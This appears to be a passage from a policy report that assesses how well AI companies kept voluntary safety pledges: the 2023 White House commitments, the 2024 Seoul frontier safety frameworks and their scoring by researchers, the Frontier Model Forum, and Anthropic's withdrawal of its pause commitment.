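Auditors first examined the code in the 2025–2026 cycle, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*. Platforms choose their own auditors, which limits the auditors' independence. DSA Observatory's *What are DSA audits doing for systemic risk enforcement?* (2025) singles out X, which changed auditors after FTI Consulting gave it a fairly critical first audit. Scott and Jahangir (2026), in *5 Things to Know About the Digital Services Act 2026 Risk Reports*, found that many auditors in the 2026 audits declined to judge areas already under investigation because they lacked the regulators' confidential information. An audit can therefore omit the conduct that most concerns the Commission.

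The Commission has started to issue fines under the DSA, though the main cases so far do not rest on the disinformation code. It fined X in December 2025 over its advertising database and researchers' access to data, and Infokava's *EU accuses Meta of failing to protect Facebook and Instagram users* gives the amount as 120 million euros. It also fined AliExpress, an online marketplace, 550 million euros over illegal, unsafe or counterfeit products. In December 2026 the Commission preliminarily found that Meta had done too little about scam advertisements. Help Net Security's *Meta risks hefty EU fine over millions of scam ads* (2026) reports that Meta rejects the finding and could be fined up to 6 percent of its worldwide turnover.

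X's case shows that a platform can leave the code and still face penalties for some of the same failings. In July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to open up its data, subject to an independent audit, although a board of national regulators had considered the plan insufficient, according to The Brussels Times' *EU accepts X's overhaul plan but flags critical gaps in compliance*. For the platforms that stayed, the legal threat depends on whether the Commission is willing to enforce the law. Quaritsch (2026), in *How Has the DSA Performed in Protecting Election Integrity?*, warns that American threats of trade retaliation may weaken the platforms' incentive to comply. She also finds that outsiders still know too little about what happens on platforms during elections to judge whether their safeguards are adequate. The Commission began a formal evaluation of the DSA, including its codes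 of conduct, in December 2026 and aims to finish it by November 2027.

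## The 2023 White House AI commitments and what signers did

On July 21, 2023, Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Inflection, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI made eight commitments to the Biden administration. This was the first major safety pledge that AI companies made to a government, and it had no numerical target, reporting schedule or auditor. Eight more companies signed that September: Adobe, Cohere, IBM, Nvidia, Palantir, Salesforce, Scale AI and Stability AI. Apple joined in July 2024, bringing the total to 16.

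### What the companies promised

The White House's *Ensuring Safe, Secure, and Trustworthy AI* (2023) lists the commitments. The signers promised to:

- test their models by red-teaming, in which people inside and outside the company try to provoke dangerous behavior, such as help with biological weapons
- share information about risks with governments and one another
- protect unreleased model weights, the learned numbers that anyone who steals a model needs in order to run it
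- reward outsiders who find and report flaws
- help users recognize AI-generated sound and images, for instance with watermarks
- publish reports on the abilities, limits and safety tests of major new models
- research risks to society, such as bias and loss of privacy
- develop AI that helps with problems such as cancer and climate change

Some of the commitments require little that a firm wouldn't do anyway. Every developer wants to keep its model weights from competitors, and the White House text describes them as core intellectual property. Other commitments are so vague that a firm could hardly break them. The one on red-teaming lists five areas to test, including a model's ability to copy itself, but doesn't specify how much testing is enough or what result should stop a release. Signers also "commit generally to empowering trust and safety teams", which almost any company with such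 a team could claim to have done.

The July text was also narrow. Its commitments on particular models covered only those more powerful overall than any then on the market, including OpenAI's GPT-4. A company could release a model as good as GPT-4 without being committed to publishing a safety report on it. For the September signers, the White House instead set the threshold at each company's own most advanced model.

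The administration called the commitments "only a first step" toward binding obligations, and the companies said they intended to keep them until regulation covered the same issues. The White House's *Biden-Harris Administration Secures Voluntary Commitments from Eight Additional Artificial Intelligence Companies* (2023) described the pledge as a bridge to government action.

### Thirty yes-or-no questions

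The White House set up no body to check compliance. Wang, Huang and two other university researchers made the most thorough attempt in *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, published in final form in October 2025. They turned the eight commitments into 30 yes-or-no indicators, such as whether a company has a program to detect insider threats, and scored all 16 signers on each.

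A company earned a point if its own public documents showed that it had done what the indicator required. It got nothing if the researchers found no document or only a vague one. They counted what companies had published by the end of 2024 and ignored leaks, journalism and outside analysis. Two of the four researchers scored all 480 items independently and agreed on 363, or 75.6 percent. The researchers call this substantial agreement, but two people guessing at random would agree on about half of such questions. Unclear wording in the commitments was a main cause of the disagreements, which all four researchers settled by discussion.

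OpenAI scored highest, with 25 of 30 points (83.3 percent), and Apple lowest, with four. The mean score is 53.3 percent in the body of the paper's final version, 54 percent in its abstract, and 52 percent in an earlier version. This table groups the scores Wang and colleagues published for each company.

| Commitment | July 2023 signers | September 2023 signers | Apple | All 16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
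| Red-teaming | 57% | 21% | 0% | 35% |
| Sharing information | 75% | 38% | 25% | 53% |
| Protecting model weights | 38% | 13% | 0% | 23% |
| Rewarding reports of flaws | 71% | 6% | 0% | 34% |
| Marking AI-generated content | 100% | 97% | 0% | 92% |
| Public reports | 76% | 61% | 14% | 64% |
| Research on risks to society | 71% | 41% | 50% | 55% |
| Society's greatest challenges | 43% | 33% | 0% | 35% |
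| All 30 indicators | 69% | 45% | 13% | 53% |

The average score for protecting weights is 23 percent in the table but 17 percent in the abstract, where 11 companies have zero. The difference comes from Palantir, which the researchers gave all three points by default because, as far as they knew, it didn't develop frontier models. Giving Palantir zero instead produces both of the abstract's figures. None of the nine later signers published evidence that it protected its weights.

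The score for marking AI-generated content is also high largely because the researchers gave full marks by default to the half of the companies that had no flagship model that produced sound or images. All 16 companies publicly reported what their models could do, which also helps advertise them, but only five published safety evaluations that met the researchers' standard.

### Later signers and adverse selection

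The July signers averaged 69.0 percent and the September signers 44.6 percent. Adverse selection could explain this pattern if weaker companies joined once the pledge had gained a good reputation. Apple's 13.3 percent also fits this explanation, but Apple had only five months between signing and the cutoff, while both earlier groups had more than 15.

Adverse selection requires that companies choose whether to join, and it isn't clear how free that choice was. Elon Musk's company xAI did not sign, and FedScoop's *Where Biden's voluntary AI commitments go from here* could not establish whether it had declined or was not invited. Wang and colleagues also scored only signers, while a proper test would compare them with companies that stayed out, as King and Lenox did in the chemical industry.

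Company size is a poor explanation for the gap in scores. Apple, one of the world's largest companies, came last, and IBM, Nvidia and Salesforce scored about half the available points. Anthropic, far smaller than any of them, came second.

Whether a company develops frontier models predicts its score better than its signing date does. The six members of the Frontier Model Forum, an industry association for the safety of such models, had the six highest scores. Wang and colleagues put their average at 74.4 percent, against 40.7 percent for the other ten companies. Inflection, which signed in July but did not belong to the Forum, scored 36.7 percent, level with the weakest September signers. One company is weak evidence, but its score suggests that the kind of business mattered more than the date of signing. Forum membership also earned points because the researchers accepted it as evidence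 for two of the indicators on sharing information, but this accounts for at most 7 points of the 34-point gap between members and the other companies.

Some commitments didn't fit some signers. A company that builds products on other developers' models may have no weights of its own to protect. But poor fit on the commitments about weights and AI-generated content doesn't explain the gap between the July and September groups, because leaving those commitments out widens it from 24 points to 28. The July group then averages 68 percent and the September group 40 percent. Poor fit could still affect the other commitments, since a company that adapts someone else's model may leave much of the red-teaming to the original developer.

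The rewards for reporting flaws are the best evidence that the later signers really did less. Only Adobe earned a point among the nine, though several of the others were large software companies that could easily have afforded a bounty program. Companies also have a strong reason to publicize a bounty, since people who haven't heard of it won't send in reports. A company that didn't publicize one therefore probably had no program that clearly covered AI.

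Later signers therefore documented less, and probably did less, but the figures don't show that they signed to hide a bad record. The most likely explanation for the gap is that safety testing was already part of the frontier developers' work. Even so, all 16 companies could cite the same White House pledge, and outsiders couldn't tell from the list of signers which of them had documented 25 of the 30 items and which had documented four.

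### Disclosure as a measure of compliance

A company that says nothing may still be keeping its promises. Salesforce reported 19 internal red-teaming exercises and two external ones, but it earned no points for red-teaming because it gave too little detail about them.

The commitment to secure model weights scored worst, even though the record of Responsible Care suggests that companies work hardest on promises that protect themselves. Secrecy matters more here than for any other commitment, because publishing defenses in detail helps thieves, so the low score may reflect caution rather than neglect. Wang and colleagues accept that complete openness would be unwise, but they point out that at least one company met each of the three indicators, so the others could probably say more without weakening their security.

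Wang and colleagues concede that only the sixth commitment, on public reports, promised publication. They still think it fair to judge companies by what they disclose, since the companies made their promises in public and have said they support transparency. Their case is slightly stronger than they allow, because signers also promised under the first commitment to disclose their red-teaming and safety procedures. Under these two commitments, which averaged 64 and 35 percent, a company that discloses nothing about a model within the pledge's scope has broken its promise. For the other six, a zero means only that the researchers found no adequate public evidence.

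Disclosure can also make a company look better than it is. OpenAI earned full marks for red-teaming, largely because of its published safety report for a model called o1. But Transformer's *AI companies are falling short on their promises to the White House* cites a 2024 Washington Post article in which a whistleblower said that OpenAI had planned the launch party for GPT-4o, an earlier model, before knowing whether the model was safe. The company reportedly rushed through its internal tests in a week. Wang and colleagues excluded such reporting under their rules. They also gave Meta the point for protecting children because it works with two child-safety organizations, although they noted that encryption on its platforms prevents the detection of child sexual exploitation.

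Outsiders disagreed about whether OpenAI's bounty program covered problems with its models, although anyone could look up the program. Zach Stein-Perlman, an independent researcher, told Transformer that it excluded them, despite the commitment. He also thought the commitment's wording was so vague that even a bounty with many exclusions arguably complied. Wang and colleagues gave OpenAI both bounty points and cited a 2023 company document as evidence that the program did cover model problems.

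Companies that judged their own compliance were more generous than the researchers. Meta said it had kept the promise to share information by publishing material about its models, but the researchers gave credit only for sharing that went beyond publication. They praised Anthropic for a web page that lists what it has done on each commitment, but didn't treat the page as proof of compliance.

None of these scores shows what the companies would have done without the pledge. The Benton Institute's *AI companies promised to self-regulate one year ago. What's changed?*, a digest of a review by MIT Technology Review, describes more red-teaming and watermarking after a year but does not establish what the commitments changed. According to FedScoop, many of the commitments covered issues the companies would probably have worked on anyway. The pledge may have prompted Anthropic, Google, Microsoft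 and OpenAI to found the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, the month in which they promised to establish or join such a body, though they could already have been planning it.

### The Brennan Center's check of an election pledge

The Brennan Center, a policy institute at New York University, faced the same problem when it examined another voluntary pledge. In February 2024, 27 technology companies signed the AI Elections Accord in Munich, promising to combat deceptive AI content about elections. Several of them, including Google, Microsoft and OpenAI, had also signed the White House commitments. The Center asked these companies about both pledges but published ratings only for the elections accord.

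The companies had three chances to report. According to the Brennan Center's *Tech Companies Pledged to Protect Elections from AI* (2025), 85 percent gave some information to Senator Mark Warner, who wrote to them in May 2024. Fewer than half sent an update for the accord's website, and 12 of the 27 answered the Center that winter. Across all three, companies addressed an average of 66.4 percent of the commitments. They may have taken a senator's letter more seriously than a researcher's email, but timing may also explain the difference, since Warner wrote before the American election and the Center wrote after it.

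The Brennan Center's *How Tech Companies Performed on Their Promises to Protect Elections from AI* (2025) accepted every company claim as true and rated a commitment "not met" if the company reported nothing about it. Companies that submitted no report received 65.5 percent of the "not met" ratings. These ratings are therefore an even weaker measure of conduct than Wang and colleagues' scores. However, the accord's signers had promised to be transparent with the public, so not reporting was itself a failure. The Center concluded that many companies had gained goodwill by signing without having to account for what they did next.

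The replies also show that a direct question can produce little information. The Center asked Amazon to address each White House commitment by number. Schrantz (2025), replying for Amazon, described red-teaming, industry partnerships and watermarks. On security, the reply covered the encryption of customers' data but not how Amazon protects its model weights.

### A first draft of policy

Several people told Transformer in 2024 that the commitments were a good first step. Officials could agree on them faster than they could pass a law, and could see early versions of possible rules in practice. On this view, even an uneven record is useful, because legislators can see from it which promises need clearer definitions. Shannon Kellogg, an Amazon executive, called the commitments a foundation for companies' later work with governments around the world.

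Later pledges offer some support for this. In 2024 the White House agreed commitments against AI-generated sexual abuse images, and Wang and colleagues say these avoided some of the earlier faults. For example, Meta and Microsoft accepted different duties that matched their services. Governments secured further promises from AI companies in Seoul that year. The researchers recommend that future pledges specify what counts as compliance and require companies to report on each promise, perhaps six months after signing.

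A draft is useful only if someone finishes it. Chris Painter of METR told Transformer that AI would eventually need "external assessments with teeth", and the White House had said much the same in 2023.

### After the change of administration

Donald Trump won the presidential election in November 2024 after vowing to repeal Biden's executive order on AI. FedScoop then asked all 16 signers whether they would keep the commitments. Only Inflection, Scale AI and Nvidia clearly said yes. Anthropic and Microsoft declined to comment, while OpenAI, Amazon, IBM and Salesforce sent general statements about safety or working with the government. The three companies that reaffirmed the commitments had scores of 37, 40 and 50 percent, so reaffirming them did not indicate how well a company had documented keeping them.

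Nicol Turner Lee of the Brookings Institution told FedScoop that she expected less federal pressure on companies to act in the public interest. In the model of Maxwell, Lyon and Hackett, less pressure would reduce voluntary effort. Cobun Zweifel-Keegan of the International Association of Privacy Professionals thought companies were unlikely to stop investing in many of the same issues. Wang and colleagues' evidence stops three weeks before Trump took office, so it can't settle the question.

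Trump rescinded the executive order in January 2025, but Wang and colleagues report that the companies' commitments "were not undone". The White House reached a new accord with AI companies, also voluntary, in 2026. Because the 2023 pledge was to last until regulation replaced it, it formally remains in force for as long as the government chooses not to regulate.

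## The 2024 Seoul commitments and the safety frameworks they produced

On May 21, 2024, ten months after the first White House pledge, the British and South Korean governments announced the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul. Unlike the earlier pledge, these commitments had a deadline. Computer Weekly's *AI Seoul Summit* reported that sixteen companies signed, from countries that included the United States, China and the United Arab Emirates. Four more signed later.

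Each signer promised to publish a safety framework, a document describing which dangerous capabilities a developer tests for and what it will do if it finds them. The law firm Freshfields notes that signers had to release the details before the next summit, held in Paris in February 2025.

*Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025) quotes the main passages of the pledge. Signers agreed to assess a model's risks before deploying it and, "as appropriate", before and during training. They also agreed to set thresholds at which a severe risk became intolerable, and to explain what they would do if a model reached one. They promised "not to develop or deploy a model or system at all" if they couldn't get the risk back below the threshold. The pledge also repeated several White House commitments, including one to report publicly on what models can and can't do.

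OpenAI's framework, which METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) quotes at length, ties safeguards to capability thresholds. In biology and chemistry, a model reaches the "High" threshold if it can help someone with basic technical training create a known threat. OpenAI promises not to deploy such a model until safeguards have sufficiently reduced the risk. A model reaches the "Critical" threshold if, for example, it can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, and OpenAI then requires safeguards during development as well.

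Under the Seoul commitments, each company sets its own risk thresholds and judges whether its models have reached them. A company could technically keep its promise by setting a threshold so high that none of its models would ever reach it. The commitments also created no body to review the frameworks and no penalty for failing to publish one.

### Twelve frameworks from twenty signers

Four companies had published a framework by September 2024, according to *A Grading Rubric for AI Safety Frameworks* (2024). The count closest to the deadline comes from an early, undated version of METR's running list, *Frontier AI Safety Policies*, which had 11 frameworks, including a draft from xAI. METR counted 12 in March 2025, after Nvidia had published its framework, and the total was unchanged that December.

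The twelve are Amazon, Anthropic, Cohere, G42, Google DeepMind, Magic, Meta, Microsoft, Naver, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI. In December 2025 METR listed six signers that had published nothing: 01.AI, Inflection AI, MiniMax, Mistral AI, the Technology Innovation Institute and Zhipu AI. It separately listed IBM, which had summarized its existing practices, and Samsung, which had published a framework for AI that runs on its devices. *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* is stricter and counts eight signers as having broken the promise.

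Little had changed by the middle of 2026. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), which grades the largest developers, found that Mistral and Zhipu (now Z.ai) still had no published framework on June 3. Mistral may have an unpublished one, because it has signed the EU's code for general-purpose AI, which requires signers to give the EU's AI Office a framework. In the latest count of all 20 Seoul signatories, 12 had published frameworks.

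Shirking is usually hard to detect, but anyone could check whether a signer had published a framework, and METR listed those that hadn't. The six companies still published nothing. If detection was practically certain, being caught must have done them less harm than complying would have, and a minimal framework is a small burden. They may have worried more about the legal risk of putting commitments in writing than about the work of drafting them. Either way, they lost little by waiting. The UK government's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024) records one update to the list of signers, on February 7, 2025, which added names and removed none.

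### Before and after May 2024

Three of the original 16 signers already had a framework when they signed. Anthropic released its first in September 2023, according to METR's *Published company policies*, and OpenAI followed that December. Google DeepMind published its own four days before the Seoul announcement. These three firms largely pledged to do what they were already doing.

The other nine published after the summit. The total rose from four to 12 in the six months around the Paris deadline and then stopped rising. If frameworks had simply been gaining popularity, more companies should have published later in 2025, when the EU and California were writing rules that referred to such documents. The pause after March could also mean that the willing signers had all published by then, but the clustering before it is hard to explain without the deadline. The pledge probably led several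 companies to write down a policy, or to write it sooner.

Comparing signers with non-signers gives a weaker result. All 12 companies that have published a framework signed the pledge, and the large developers that did not sign, such as Alibaba and DeepSeek, have published none. But the three Chinese signers, 01.AI, MiniMax and Zhipu, haven't published one either, so signing made no visible difference among Chinese companies.

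It is harder to establish whether the frameworks changed how companies build and release models. In the Future of Life Institute's 2026 index, Anthropic and Meta said most measures in their frameworks were in operation. The index describes implementation at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and xAI as still in progress, two years after Seoul. These assessments rest largely on the companies' own accounts.

The index also cites Anthropic's Mythos as a system whose capabilities the company judged too consequential to release without strong restrictions. Frameworks are supposed to produce this kind of restraint, but Anthropic had a framework eight months before Seoul, so the case is stronger evidence for frameworks than for the joint pledge.

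### How many frameworks contain the promised limits

A company could publish a framework without including the limits it had promised in Seoul. In December 2025, METR checked the 12 frameworks for nine common elements, three of which correspond closely to the Seoul pledge.

| Element | Frameworks that include it | Frameworks that lack it |
|---|---|---|
| Thresholds for dangerous capabilities | 9 | Cohere, Naver, Nvidia |
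| Conditions for halting deployment | 9 | Cohere, Magic, Nvidia |
| Conditions for halting development | 8 | Amazon, Cohere, Naver, xAI |

Only Anthropic, G42, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI have all three. These six are half of the companies that published safety frameworks and fewer than a third of those that signed the Seoul commitments.

Even this count is generous, because METR recorded whether each element was present, not how firmly the company committed to it. For example, METR credits xAI with thresholds, although xAI's document describes thresholds that the company "may utilize". Meta's critical threshold applies only if a model would "uniquely" enable a catastrophe, so a model that matched a dangerous one already on the market might not reach it.

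### SaferAI's scores

SaferAI, a nonprofit that studies risk management, has made the most detailed assessment of how firm the commitments are. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, scored the 12 documents on 65 criteria, which they adapted from practice in industries such as nuclear power and aviation. The criteria cover four subjects, each worth a quarter of the total:

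- how the company identifies risks
- how it decides which risks are acceptable
- what it does to reduce them
- who makes the decisions and who checks them

A company could score 0, 10, 25, 50, 75, 90 or 100 percent on each criterion. A promise that it "will" do something earned more than a statement that it "may consider" doing it. One researcher scored the first three subjects, another scored the fourth, and two more reviewed all the scores for consistency. The researchers published a quotation and a reason for each of the 780 scores.

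The scores were low, ranging from 8 percent for Cohere to 34 percent for Anthropic, with a median of 18. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that they were measuring a young industry against ones with decades of experience. But a company that copied the best existing commitment on every criterion would score 54 percent, three times the median. Much of the shortfall therefore isn't due to unsolved science.

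The gap is widest for governance, where the best existing commitments together would score 75 percent and the median company scores 20 percent. Banks and nuclear operators have long had risk officers, internal auditors and board committees on risk. Seven of the 12 AI companies scored zero for internal audit in their frameworks, and only Anthropic described a dedicated risk executive in detail. The low scores for deciding which risks are acceptable are harder to blame on a lack of effort, because perhaps nobody yet knows how to measure some of those risks.

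Commitments to external audits vary just as much. G42, from the United Arab Emirates, promises an annual external audit of its compliance. Anthropic promises a review about once a year of whether it followed its procedures, but not of whether they worked. Most of the other companies make no firm commitment to such an audit.

SaferAI's scores, like Wang and colleagues' scores for the White House pledge, measure what companies publish rather than what they do. SaferAI suggests that smaller companies may find it easier to make ambitious promises because fewer people press them to deliver. SaferAI also helped G42 write its framework, which came third with 24 percent. It discloses this and publishes its reasoning, so readers can check the score, but it isn't fully independent when it assesses that framework.

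### The Future of Life Institute's grades

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, grades companies more broadly. Its July 2026 index covers nine developers and 37 indicators in six areas, including safety frameworks. Seven outside experts assigned letter grades after reviewing public documents and the companies' answers to a survey, though not every expert graded every area. Each expert chose how to weight the indicators, and the institute averaged the grades, counting an A as 4 points and an F as 0.

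| Company | SaferAI score | Institute's grade for framework | Institute's overall score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 34% | B− | 2.66 |
| OpenAI | 33% | C+ | 2.28 |
| G42 | 24% | not graded | not graded |
| Meta | 21% | C− | 1.32 |
| Google DeepMind | 20% | C | 2.01 |
| Microsoft | 18% | not graded | not graded |
| Amazon | 18% | not graded | not graded |
| xAI | 16% | D | 0.65 |
| Nvidia | 16% | not graded | not graded |
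| Magic | 11% | not graded | not graded |
| Naver | 10% | not graded | not graded |
| Cohere | 8% | not graded | not graded |

The two assessments both rank Anthropic first, OpenAI second and xAI last among the five companies they have in common, and differ only on whether Meta or Google DeepMind comes third. SaferAI separates those two by one percentage point, which means little on such a coarse scale. Stelling and colleagues attribute Meta's slight lead to its more explicit descriptions of how a catastrophe might happen, and to Google DeepMind's habit of saying that it "may" act.

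The institute used SaferAI's list of indicators and much of its evidence, so their agreement is weaker confirmation than two independent assessments would provide. However, the experts set the grades themselves, and in some cases they reviewed newer documents. SaferAI assessed the May 2025 version of Anthropic's policy, which Anthropic replaced in February 2026.

SaferAI and the institute agree less on how good the best frameworks are. The institute's B− sounds respectable and SaferAI's 34 percent sounds like a failure, but much of that difference comes from the scales. SaferAI compares companies with mature industries, while the institute's experts gave letter grades by their own standards. The experts' written comments are closer to SaferAI's view. They complained that thresholds are rarely quantitative, that OpenAI's leaders can overrule its safety advisers, and that it isn't clear who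 at Google DeepMind has the authority to stop a release.

The institute's overall score measures much more than compliance with the Seoul pledge. It includes a company's record on privacy, military work and whistleblowers, as well as whether the company answered the institute's survey and whether it endorsed a 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence. A company can have sound reasons not to endorse that call. Still, the overall scores show that publishing a framework guarantees little, since Z.ai and Alibaba, which have none, both scored higher than xAI, which has one.

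In July 2025, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2025) gave Anthropic's safety framework a C and Google DeepMind's a D+. The December edition raised both to a C+. Anthropic's grade rose again in 2026, to a B−, even though the company had by then dropped its promise to pause unilaterally, so a framework can evidently become more detailed and less binding at the same time. One reviewer said that dropping the promise had undermined frameworks across the industry.

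### Rewriting the frameworks

The pledge let companies revise their frameworks, and they have done so often. Anthropic alone has published nine versions since 2023. Revision is reasonable when the technology changes this fast, but it also lets a company remove a commitment it would otherwise break.

Stelling and colleagues compared two versions of xAI's safety framework and two of Google DeepMind's. xAI's February 2025 draft committed the company to having outsiders test its safeguards and to notifying the police immediately in certain cases. The final version, in August, dropped the commitment to outside testing and said that xAI "may" notify the police. It also left out the draft's specific capability thresholds. In July, between the two versions, xAI released Grok 4, whose performance on cyber tests exceeded the thresholds in the draft.

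Google DeepMind's changes were subtler. One threshold had referred to a model that could substantially speed up AI research, for example to twice its 2020–2024 rate. The newer framework kept the word "substantially" but removed the figure. It also replaced the names of three internal safety councils with the phrase "appropriate governance function". Neither company explained the changes that SaferAI marked down. The companies may have had good reasons, and their internal practice may not have changed, but outsiders no longer have the details they would need to check.

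### The dispute over Gemini 2.5 Pro

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro, then its most capable model, on March 25, 2025, without a safety report. A Google executive said in early April that the release was experimental and that the company had already run safety tests. On April 16, Google published a short model card, the document in which it usually describes such tests. A fuller version followed on April 28, almost five weeks after the public gained access.

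That August, 60 British parliamentarians from several parties accused Google DeepMind of breaking the Seoul commitments, in an open letter published by the campaign group PauseAI. They complained that the company had released safety details too late, and that it had mentioned outside testers in the fuller document without naming them or saying whether they included a government institute. They asked Google to set a timetable for future reports.

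Google told TIME magazine that it was fulfilling its public commitments, including those from Seoul, and that Gemini 2.5 had gone through rigorous checks. It named several outside testers, including the UK's AI Security Institute, but said the institute had received the model only after its release.

The complaint that Google's report was late is fair, but the wording of the pledge doesn't clearly support it. Signers promised to report publicly on their models' capabilities and limits, and set no date. They also promised to assess risks before deployment. Google says it did, but outsiders couldn't confirm this in March, which is why the report's timing matters. Calling the release experimental is a weak defense, because the public can misuse an experimental model as easily as a finished one.

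The second complaint concerns the signers' promise to explain how, if at all, outsiders take part in assessing risks. Google disclosed very little about this in its first documents and named the testers only when a journalist asked. But the pledge doesn't require companies to name the testers of each model. Google went against the pledge's purpose, but its wording is too vague to prove a breach, and nobody had the authority to decide whether there was one.

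xAI promised in its safety framework to share the results of its evaluations, but according to Stelling and colleagues, it released Grok 4 without a model card. Specific promises make breaches easier to identify, so a company that expects to fall short has a reason to keep its promises vague.

### The Frontier Model Forum

The AI industry's nearest equivalent to the chemical or nuclear associations is the Frontier Model Forum, which Amazon and Meta joined in 2024. Its four founders had announced three conditions for membership. A company had to develop and deploy frontier models, show a strong commitment to making them safe, and be willing to contribute to the Forum's work, such as by joining shared projects.

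The second condition could in principle keep careless companies out, but the announcement didn't define it precisely. A precise test, such as a published framework with thresholds and an external audit, would be easy to add. The founders also didn't set out a procedure for expelling a member that stopped meeting the conditions.

In 2025 the Forum announced a more concrete commitment. Firms including Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI had signed an agreement to share information about flaws that could compromise a model's safety or security, attempts to gain unauthorized access to models, and capabilities that could cause large-scale harm. In February 2026 the Forum said that members had shared such information. The Future of Life Institute points out that the Forum did not say which firms had shared what, so outsiders can't tell whether every member contributes information or some only receive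 it.

Forum members did better than other signers on the Seoul pledge. All six published a framework, compared with six of the other 14 signers. SaferAI gave the members an average score of 24 percent, and the six non-members that published an average of 14 percent. Membership may have helped, since the Forum has issued guidance on what a framework should contain. But three of the members had frameworks before the Seoul summit, and the members include some of the richest companies in the world. As with the White House pledge, the Forum's members may already have been the companies doing the most safety work.

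The Forum lacks most of what gave the nuclear operators' institute its influence. It doesn't inspect its members or grade them in front of their rivals, and no insurer requires them to belong. The chemical distributors risked losing their suppliers if they were expelled, but an expelled AI company would keep its chips, customers and staff. It would lose its rivals' warnings about security flaws and dangerous capabilities, and losing those warnings could make its models more dangerous to everyone else.

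## Promises to pause or slow AI development that depend on rivals

An AI company risks more by promising to stop developing a model than by making any other safety pledge. Writing a safety framework takes some staff time, but a developer that stops while its rivals continue may lose customers, researchers and investors to them. Anthropic made such a promise in 2023 and withdrew it in February 2026. It now promises to delay a model only while the company is well ahead of its rivals or when they are being careful too.

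### Anthropic's promise and its removal

In its first Responsible Scaling Policy, published in September 2023, Anthropic promised to "pause the scaling and/or delay the deployment of new models" if their abilities outpaced its safety procedures. In October 2024 it made the policy more flexible and lengthened the interval between some assessments from three months to six. It said it was keeping its "commitment not to train or deploy models unless we have implemented adequate safeguards".

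Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) no longer contains the company's commitment to pause. Anthropic argues that the danger to society depends on what all developers do. If one paused and the others didn't, the least careful would set the pace, and the one that paused would fall too far behind to do useful safety research. Anthropic acknowledged that this situation had not yet arisen but thought it likely enough to prepare for. According to Firstpost's *Anthropic no longer bound by its own AI safety pauses*, the company also blamed "heightened competition" and a lack of effective regulation.

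The new policy separates what Anthropic will do regardless of its rivals from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For example, if an AI model could help experts create new biological weapons, the policy recommends that its developer protect it against well-funded attackers. For such models, Anthropic itself plans to apply safeguards at least as strong as its current ones to more kinds of misuse. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* notes that the company did not lower any existing safeguard, though the analysts' initial reaction to the update was "rather negative".

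Anthropic also committed to publishing a report on its models' risks every three to six months, and a list of safety goals on which it grades itself. If it justifies going ahead by arguing that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, its board and its oversight trust must approve the report. Outsiders must review a report on an exceptionally capable model if the public version leaves out important information.

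Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow Anthropic closely believe it broke its commitments, and that some of them concluded that no AI company's safety promises are worth anything. He also asks why any other developer should make a commitment that Anthropic couldn't keep.

Anthropic changed its policy openly and gave its reasons, so this was not shirking in the usual sense. But a promise to stop at a certain point is tested only when the company gets there, and Anthropic withdrew this one before the situation it feared had arisen, after receiving credit for it for more than two years. The competition was also foreseeable. According to Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*, a board member wrote that the new system avoided "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Ulysses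 had his crew tie him to the mast because he expected to change his mind, and a promise to stop is meant to guard against the same problem.

The best defense of the change is that few people would have believed the old promise once a rival was about to overtake the company. A company that admits in advance that it might not keep such a promise at least gives governments time to act.

### Promises with conditions

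Anthropic kept two narrower promises to delay. Both concern models that could compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year. If Anthropic has such a model and clear evidence that no competitor will have one soon, it will wait until it can make a strong argument that it has contained the risk of catastrophe, though it may stop waiting once it no longer believes it has a significant lead. If instead it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay its own model until it is at least as safe as theirs. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect in July, still includes an appendix of commitments about competitors.

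Neither promise applies when several developers are equally advanced and one of them is careless, which is probably when a pause would matter most. A pause under the first promise also can't outlast the company's lead, because a company that is six months ahead uses up its lead by waiting six months.

Other developers' commitments can also depend on what rivals do. In its April 2025 Preparedness Framework, OpenAI said it might reduce its safeguards if another company released a model with dangerous capabilities and no comparable protections. It would first have to confirm the release and judge that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk, and it would have to announce the change and keep its safeguards stronger than the rival's. Google DeepMind said in its 2025 framework that its adoption of the framework's measures might depend on whether other developers adopted similar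 ones. Meta's threshold for models that "uniquely" enable a catastrophe can have a similar effect. Anthropic's 2024 policy had a footnote allowing it to lower its safeguards if another developer crossed a danger threshold without equivalent protections.

A condition can make a promise more believable by excluding cases in which keeping it would ruin the company. It can also give rivals a reason to be careful, if their caution triggers the promise. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, two firms can sustain a slower pace this way because each would start racing again if the other did.

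Outsiders have to be able to check the condition in such a promise, and what the promise requires when nobody knows whether the condition holds also matters. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless the company confirms that a rival has released a dangerous model. Anthropic's promise to match careful competitors applies only once the company has strong evidence about all of them, and it warns that it will often lack the information to tell. Uncertainty therefore keeps OpenAI's safeguards in force but releases Anthropic from its duty to delay. Each company also decides for itself whether its condition holds, although it has an interest in the answer.

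A condition that covers every rival is also hard to meet, because one secretive or careless developer is enough to cancel the promise. If each rival independently had an 80 percent chance of providing strong evidence of its safety, the chance that all of them would do so would be 64 percent with two rivals and only 33 percent with five.

OpenAI's clause has a different weakness in that a company could cut its safeguards sharply and still be more careful than its rival. On an invented scale of 0 to 10, if a rival releases a model with safeguards of 2, a company at 8 could drop to 3. The requirement not to increase the overall risk should prevent most such cases, but OpenAI would be judging its own effect on that risk. If several companies had the same clause, a single reckless release could lead all of them to weaken their safeguards.

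### The calls for a slower pace in 2026

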